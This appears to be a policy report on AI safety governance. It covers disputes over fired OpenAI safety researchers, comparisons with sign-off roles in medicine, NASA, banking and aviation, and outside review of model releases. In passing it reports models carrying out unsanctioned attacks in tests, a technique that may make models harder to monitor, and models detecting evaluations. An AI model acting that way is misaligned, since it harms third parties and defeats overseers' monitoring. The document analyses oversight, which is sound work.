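OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

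The researchers have been more specific:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
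- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source for an article in The Information about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

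OpenAI says the rules were clear, but the researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Someone with access to the dated policies and the messages to METR could check whether the rules were clear. The SSC is well placed to do so, but none of the three bodies appears to have replied in public.

Even on the researchers' account, the reporting rules would have given them limited help. They do not allege in the letter that OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework, and they mostly describe ordinary safety work with outsiders, not a complaint. OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to an "outside authority", such as a regulator or Congress. METR is a private organisation, and SB 53 does not list such bodies among the permitted recipients either. The policy also classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties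 and improper system access as misconduct. A researcher who tells METR too much may therefore be breaking the policy, even though it protects good-faith reports to the attorney general.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation also depends on motive. It covers punishing someone for using their rights under the policy, or acting with intent to discourage others from raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak. If OpenAI fired Korbak and the others for genuine misconduct, that fear would not make the dismissals retaliation, but it could still stop staff from taking the next warning to the SAG.

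They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would be worth doing whoever is right about the dismissals, especially as OpenAI has promised to let evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators will learn little if employees are unsure what they may share.

### When nobody has broken a rule

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he complained that the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care, not that a rule was missing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees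 periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process" (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He was predicting breaches rather than reporting one, although many news reports called him a whistleblower.

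Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in the company to protect. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic. Those shares don't make his warning insincere, but they make his financial position more complicated than the headlines about lost equity suggested.

The table shows how different complaints would fare, from a clear breach to a general objection.

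| Complaint | Is it a breach? | Anthropic's RSP channel | OpenAI's channel | SB 53, if the employee is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published report omits a worrying test score | Probably | Covered | Covered | Probably protected if the report misleads the public |
| The company releases a model without an approval its framework requires | Yes | Covered | Covered | Protected if the legal framework requires it too, or the danger is specific and substantial |
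| The chief executive rejects advice that is not binding | No | Not covered | Reviewed as a safety concern | Protected only if the danger is specific and substantial |
| The company loosens a rule by the proper procedure | No | Not covered | Reviewed as a safety concern | Protected only if the danger is specific and substantial |
| The company, or the whole industry, is moving too fast | No | Not covered | Staff may raise it, but Compliance may find that the right people decided | Probably too general |

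Robinson's and Coxon's objections belong in the last row. A channel built to find out who broke a rule could not have settled either of them and probably shouldn't try, since a Compliance team has no special standing to decide how fast a company should develop AI, whereas the board does. Anthropic gives directors quarterly updates on alleged breaches. It could also give them a regular summary of serious disagreements among safety staff, with no names attached, so that directors would learn of such objections before the people who held them resigned.

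Staff can also disagree in public and stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. There is no sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger. But a researcher in their fourth month might reasonably expect less tolerance than a well-known team leader, who is harder to replace.

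## How do other industries give safety staff the power to say no?

An AI researcher who objects to a release depends largely on their employer's tolerance. Some older industries give certain people formal power to stop a product, or forbid managers from interfering with their judgement. Five of these arrangements, from medicine, spaceflight, banking and aviation, show what makes such a power work.

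### A signature for every batch of medicine

Normally, a drug company in the EU cannot sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person approves it, so the Qualified Person can block a sale by withholding approval. To approve a batch, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the medicine's authorisation require. *Batch Release without a QP*, an article for drug manufacturers, explains that every company with a manufacturing licence must have at least one Qualified Person.

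The company usually pays the Qualified Person and can dismiss them, so refusing to sign can put their job at risk. But the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes the Qualified Person responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship with" the company, which suggests that an order from the boss does not excuse a false certificate. National authorities enforce the duty through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend someone who faces proceedings for neglecting it. A Qualified Person who gives in to pressure to sign therefore risks their career.

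The company must give the Qualified Person the facilities they need, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. It can still replace someone who refuses to give way, but the regulator will know and can ask why.

A Qualified Person's certification is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In 2018 European regulators recalled many blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan after a probable carcinogen was found in them. A change in one supplier's manufacturing process had introduced it years earlier. Qualified Persons had certified those batches, but the routine tests did not check for that impurity.

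### Trial committees that can only advise

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains that the committee works independently of the trial team and sees unblinded data, meaning it can know which patients received the drug. The committee advises the sponsor, usually a drug company, on whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor sets up the committee, normally pays its members, and makes the decision.

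According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research, in which patients may be unable to consent. For other trials, the US Food and Drug Administration offers guidance that does not bind sponsors.

These committees formally have no more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but their advice can end a very expensive project. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in a comparison group of almost the same size. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The committee advised Pfizer to stop the trial, and the company abandoned the drug within a day.

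Pfizer could hardly have dismissed a count of deaths as a matter of opinion, and it would have had to explain to doctors and regulators why it was still giving patients the drug. An AI company can more easily reject advice about a threshold, because the evidence is more ambiguous and the advice usually stays private.

### NASA's independent technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but found overconfident managers and a weakened safety programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International.

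The board wanted an independent authority to take over several decisions from the managers who ran the shuttle. Spaceflight Now reproduces the list, which included these powers:

- to set technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them
- to decide what counted as an anomaly
- to verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The authority was to be funded by NASA's headquarters instead of the shuttle programme, and it was to have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

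The first two powers would have mattered in recent AI cases. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to comply. If the company had needed a waiver from someone with no stake in the launch date, that person could have asked whether the original standard was unachievable. At OpenAI, an independent authority over anomalies might have seen that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach was more than a security problem, but only if someone had told it about the warnings.

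NASA gave the new role to its chief engineer. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes the post as independent in management and funding, and active in approving launches. But the authority came from the board's recommendation and NASA's own policy, so NASA could redesign it. After a new administrator took over in 2005, the agency moved the authority into its existing engineering departments. In 2017 it began a review of whether its system still met the board's intent, according to minutes of NASA's *Business Services Assessment (BSA) Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

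NASA's administrator, who can replace the chief engineer, also kept the authority to make the final decision on launches. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because falling foam insulation could damage it. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if that happened. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

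One safe flight does not prove Griffin right, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility for going ahead. No known dispute at OpenAI or Anthropic has left a comparable record.

### Bank risk officers, with and without power

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The bank pays the officer and can dismiss them. The Act sets requirements for the officer's expertise and reporting lines but does not require banks to give the officer a veto over risky business.

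Economists have tested statistically whether this arrangement works, with mixed results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used features of each bank's risk officer and board committee to score how strong and independent its risk management was. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lower tail risk, the danger of very large losses. One common measure of tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

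A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and make safer loans, so a link between the two would not show that the officer made the bank safer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of risk oversight by studying banks that the Dodd-Frank Act had forced to change theirs. They compared these banks with others that had complied before the law passed, and banks just above the law's size thresholds with banks just below them. They found no sign that appointing a risk officer or creating a risk committee made a bank safer, and one method gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk.

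The two findings are compatible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a risk officer, and could not tell whether that person reported to the chief executive and the committee. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong and independent risk management was. Together, the studies suggest that a risk officer's powers matter more than whether the post exists.

Creating a safety post might even make other people less careful. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. AI researchers could react to a new safety officer in the same way.

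Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, although it was large enough for the law to require one. It collapsed in March 2023. The bank had bought many of the bonds that ruined it while it still had a risk officer, so the vacancy probably did not cause the collapse. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had also changed its assumptions in ways that made its risk look smaller.

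The vacancy does reveal a weakness in the post itself. Silicon Valley Bank could continue almost all of its business without a risk officer, so it was under much less pressure to fill the job than a drug company with no Qualified Person, which cannot release its medicines until it finds one.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets qualified employees of manufacturers approve designs and aircraft on its behalf. It does this partly because it has limited staff and partly because the employees know the product. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays them and can decide their promotions, but they represent the FAA in this work. If work needs an approval that the FAA has delegated to the unit, it cannot proceed until a member of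 the unit approves it.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found that the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the plane could not act independently of the company. In several cases they did not give the FAA important safety information because no rule required them to. Some had raised the same problems inside Boeing.

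Boeing had evidence of the pressure before the crashes. More than 520 members of the unit took part in an internal survey in November 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role as company experts and FAA representatives. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% understood how to report pressure.

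Since 2005, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization* regulations have also required manufacturers to ensure that conflicting duties and other interference do not affect the unit's work. But according to the House committee, senior FAA managers sometimes overrode their own experts in ways that served Boeing's business interests.

Congress strengthened the protections in 2020. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA has had to approve each new member of such a unit individually since 2022, and it may not hand that task to the manufacturer. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's work breaks the law and faces a civil penalty.

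The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) required manufacturers to forward every allegation of interference to the FAA within two business days, normally finish investigating within 30 days, and survey ODA unit members anonymously each year. Manufacturers were not allowed to stop members from contacting the FAA directly. Interference included changing a member's pay or duties in reprisal, and giving them conflicting work even if nobody meant any harm.

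These changes reduced the problem but did not end it. In 2024 an expert panel reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*). In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The member had already determined that the plane did not meet the standards.

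The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for that incident and hundreds of other violations. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was almost $20 billion, so the company made $3.1 million in gross profit about every hour and a half.

The FAA's stronger sanction is to take back work it has delegated. It did this with the final safety check on each 737 MAX in 2019 and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did these checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July 2026, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. This shows that Boeing's staff can now inspect finished planes about as strictly as the government does, but it is weaker evidence of how they would judge a new design, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

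### What makes a refusal hold

Five features recur in these arrangements, but none of the arrangements has all five in a strong form.

| Arrangement | Named person | Personal consequences for a bad decision | Protection against dismissal | Direct line | Halt as the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Yes | Suspension or other official action | Weak; the company must report an unexpected replacement | The regulator | Yes |
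| Data monitoring committee | A group | None specific to the role | Depends on its agreement with the sponsor | The sponsor | No |
| NASA's technical authority | Yes | None specific to the role | Weak; the administrator can replace the holder | The administrator | Yes for waivers, as first designed; no for launches |
| Bank chief risk officer | Yes | None specific to the role | Weak | The board's risk committee | No |
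| Boeing's certification unit | Yes | The FAA can withdraw its approval of the person | A legal ban on reprisals | The regulator | Yes |

When one named person is responsible for a difficult decision, that person can't leave it to colleagues, and facing personal consequences gives them a reason to resist their employer. Protected tenure lets them resist with less risk of losing the job. A direct line lets them take a dispute to someone who does not work for the manager applying the pressure. If work halts by default, managers have to win the argument before they can proceed, and they can't get their way by keeping the post empty or ignoring the person in it.

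The cases support some of these features better than others. Boeing had named signatories and a default halt, but managers could still pressure the signatories because they controlled pay and schedules. This is good evidence that signatories need protected tenure. The evidence for personal liability is weaker, since fear of punishment did not keep Qualified Persons from certifying contaminated valsartan. Not all five features are necessary, since the torcetrapib committee had almost none of them and still got its way because its evidence was so clear.

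### How far the comparison holds for AI

Jonas Schuett's proposal for internal auditors at AI companies uses the three lines of defence model, which is common in banking. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, adapts audit practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance for use inside technology companies. Neither proposal would give auditors the power to stop a release.

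That power is harder to transfer to AI companies, mainly because AI lacks an agreed safety standard. A Qualified Person checks a batch against a written specification, whereas an AI safety officer has to decide whether ambiguous tests rule out a dangerous ability. METR and Anthropic both looked carefully at the evidence and disagreed about whether the models of July 2026 might have crossed a threshold. It would be unfair to end someone's career for taking either side. If officers were liable for every wrong judgement, they might reject nearly everything, or good candidates might turn down the job.

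Liability for dishonesty would be more workable. In the invented Heron case, an officer could fairly lose the post for signing a report they knew left out the 73% score, whatever the model could really do. A company could write that into an employment contract now. But a professional licence that other employers would also respect needs an outside body to grant and revoke it.

Regulators also matter for the direct line. The FAA approves the people in Boeing's unit, hears their complaints and can take back the work it delegates to them. California receives incident reports and hears complaints from AI staff, but SB 53 gives it no similar role in choosing who approves a model.

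AI companies also have a short record to learn from. Suppose 2% of products have a serious flaw. In summer 2026, Boeing was allowed to build 47 of its 737 MAX planes a month. At that rate, it would make 564 a year, and about 11 would be flawed. The FAA can compare its inspectors' findings with Boeing's and soon learn whether the company's staff are too lenient. An AI developer with ten major releases a year would average one flawed release every five years. By then, its approver and most of its tests would probably have changed.

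An AI model can also do serious harm before its release, whereas an uncertified batch of medicine does little harm in a warehouse. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked another company during a test. The safety officer's consent would therefore have to cover dangerous tests and internal use as well as release.

Several features need no agreed standard, regulator or long record, and a developer could adopt them now:

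- **A default halt.** The company names an approver and a deputy, and a release waits if both posts are empty. Anthropic already requires the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval but has published no rule for a vacancy.
- **Protected tenure.** A board committee appoints the approver, sets their pay and must agree to any dismissal. OpenAI's chief executive could no longer change the SAG's membership alone.
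- **No launch targets.** The approver has a separate budget and no responsibility for schedules or revenue, as the Columbia board recommended for NASA.
- **Control of exceptions.** Nobody may loosen a safeguard for a model close to release without the approver's consent.
- **Permission to talk.** Written rules tell safety staff what they may share with the board and with approved outside evaluators. Clear rules of this kind might have prevented the dispute over what Tomek Korbak told METR.
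- **A yearly survey about pressure.** The board receives the anonymous results directly, so managers cannot set aside a figure like Boeing's 39%.
- **A record of overruling.** If the company lets someone overrule the approver, that person signs a statement of the reasons, and the board receives it before the release.

The default halt and protected tenure should come first, because the other measures do little for an approver whom managers can ignore or replace. Protected tenure would make it harder to remove an incompetent approver, so the board would need a way to do this that the chief executive couldn't use against someone who was merely inconvenient. A quick appeal to the board committee would also matter more if the approver were hard to replace.

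A developer that adopted these rules voluntarily could also drop them, much as NASA reorganised its technical authority within a few years. The developer could make the rules harder to drop by including them in the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise the developer for ignoring its own approver, though the developer could still amend the framework.

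## Should outsiders be able to review or veto these decisions?

A developer cannot amend away a power that the law gives to someone outside the company. But outside oversight can mean anything from a published comment to a government order:

- Comment afterwards: the outsider publishes an opinion on a decision the company has already made.
- Review beforehand: the outsider examines a model or the evidence about it before release, and the company decides what to do with the findings.
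- Access from inside: the outsider works within the company for weeks or months and sees how it trains, tests and uses its models.
- Audit: the outsider checks whether the company's controls work and reports the result.
- Licence or veto: the company needs the outsider's permission to go ahead, or must stop if the outsider orders it to.

An official who can block a model may know far less about it than a less powerful evaluator who works in the company's offices.

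### Comments and tests

Formal reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports comment afterwards, since they receive each report once the executives have approved it. The LTBT must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of them removes information relevant to a disagreement. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. METR had less freedom when it did its review in the spring, because Anthropic could veto publication.

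OpenAI allows some outside review beforehand. It says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. These tests supplement OpenAI's own, and the chief executive can discount them.

Testing a nearly finished model has limits no matter who does it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The problem behind the Hugging Face breach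 arose much earlier in development, so tests before release could not have caught it.

Outside reviewers could assess a company instead of a particular release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report and could disclose a company's secrets in the public version only with that company's approval.

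### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Embedding evaluators in the company goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Its conflict-of-interest rules bar Risk Report reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it is unclear whether the same rules cover the embedded teams.

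Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison makes the AI arrangement look better than it is, because bank supervisors work for a regulator, while the evaluators are there by invitation. He doesn't describe the evaluators as having any power to stop a release.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

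Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning and selected records. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

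OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Its protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but it also lets OpenAI reject its own examiners. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction leaves a large gap, because the frameworks require the least for internal use. If an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public would not learn of it from this report.

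The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives the complete version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. Access to the committee may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because Transluce cannot stop a release but can give evidence to directors who can, and who otherwise rely on the company for information.

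Apollo Research has more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. The team planned to examine four questions:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when staff use the models
- whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it

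By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about the scope of the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo could answer part of its question about training and say little about internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so its final report should help readers judge who was right.

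In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He also wrote that it did not meet Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different, weaker promise, the White House Accord.

### The Accord and the audits

Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

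1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. These should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the other three layers.

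The second layer resembles the internal audit team that Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, and OpenAI's SSC could already serve as the fourth. The outside layer is looser than Amodei's proposal. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording as "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could do while showing the evaluator very little. No layer gives an outsider the power to stop a release.

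The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though it allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves, and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's new law as the first to require this. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its safety officer. But a developer may release several models between audits, and there is no sign that the auditors will be able to block a release.

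### Did the US government force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5?

A US government directive in effect shut down two of Anthropic's models, although the order itself was narrower. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived on 12 June, days after Fable 5's general release. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more powerful model behind it. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

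The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. The US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to search for and deal with security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

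Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order under which federal officials would examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that Trump had revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Officials could not block a model through the new review. The government had a separate power to block models, but no public procedure for reviewing them under that power.

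The table places each arrangement on the scale.

| Arrangement | Kind of outside power | Compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Comment afterwards | Sometimes, under Anthropic's own policy | No |
| Outside testing at OpenAI | Review beforehand | No | No |
| Federal vetting under the June order | Review beforehand | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Access from inside | No | No |
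| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Access from inside | No | No, though Transluce reports to the SSC, which can |
| Outside auditor under the Accord | Audit | No | No |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Audit | Yes | Apparently not |
| US export controls | Veto | Yes | Yes, in effect |
| The EU's AI Act | Veto | Yes | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |

### Who wants an outside veto?

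Anthropic supports outside review and veto power, at least on paper. Its RSP says that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every frontier developer and decide which safety arguments are adequate. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the June directive did not meet that standard.

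In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
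5. The government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

Amodei would give the government a defined administrative process for blocking internal training and use as well as public releases. He would also leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules.

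The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three principles. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) also supports letting the government block models, despite the "many huge problems" with doing so, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. The group would therefore rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on a regulator to judge each safety argument.

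The group also likes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. Using its own model, it estimates, with great uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law on frontier models should set a minimum and that liability should remain. He thinks liability is not enough on its own because companies' incentives do not match the public's. He also considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", which is a reason not to let the company's practices become the legal standard.

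The news site Transformer argued for government assessment after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should be making it. Having the best model on the market is worth a great deal, and companies that are behind have even more reason to take risks.

An outside veto would not have changed the outcome for GPT-6.1, which OpenAI held back anyway. Jackson's better evidence is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A regulator with the power to approve releases could have asked for an explanation before the release. One reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, but a company can keep that right even if a regulator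 has to approve its releases.

### Are there enough qualified reviewers?

There are few outside reviewers at present. METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, helped investigate OpenAI's breach and is one of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot. If one organisation checks several developers, a flaw in its methods could lead to the same mistake at all of them.

Apollo's pilot, which took six people four months, gives a rough idea of how many people thorough review would take. If a developer had ten major releases a year and each needed that much work, reviewing them would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. Reviewing five such developers would take 100 people. That is a lot for a small field, but Anthropic alone moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work in November. Reviewers are scarce partly because developers employ many of the experts, and a regulator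 could hire some of them using fees from developers.

Reviewers who rely on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access, and it need not invite Apollo back. Meinke complained publicly anyway, but other evaluators might keep quiet. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This would help readers discount a weak review, but it would not supply the missing evidence. A legal right of access, as in Amodei's third principle, would go further, because a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

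A regulator can also become too close to the industry. Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes overrode their own experts in Boeing's favour, and AI companies are already helping to write the standards that might later bind them. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly for that purpose. Cooling-off periods for reviewers would reduce the danger. Letting states set stricter rules would also help, because a company would then have to win over more than one regulator.

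### Secrecy and delay

Anthropic has redacted evidence from outside reviews because it might help other developers advance faster, and details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker. These are good reasons to limit what the public sees, but weaker reasons to limit what a vetted reviewer sees, and weaker still for a board committee or regulator that has to act on the findings. OpenAI already makes this distinction in its pilot by giving the SSC the unredacted report.

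Outside review does not have to delay a release for long if it starts early. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, needs six weeks to test its biological filters, and a regulator needs 30 days to review the case. If both start on the same day, the regulator finishes 12 days before the tests end and then only has to check the final results. Starting the review after the tests would delay Heron's release by another month.

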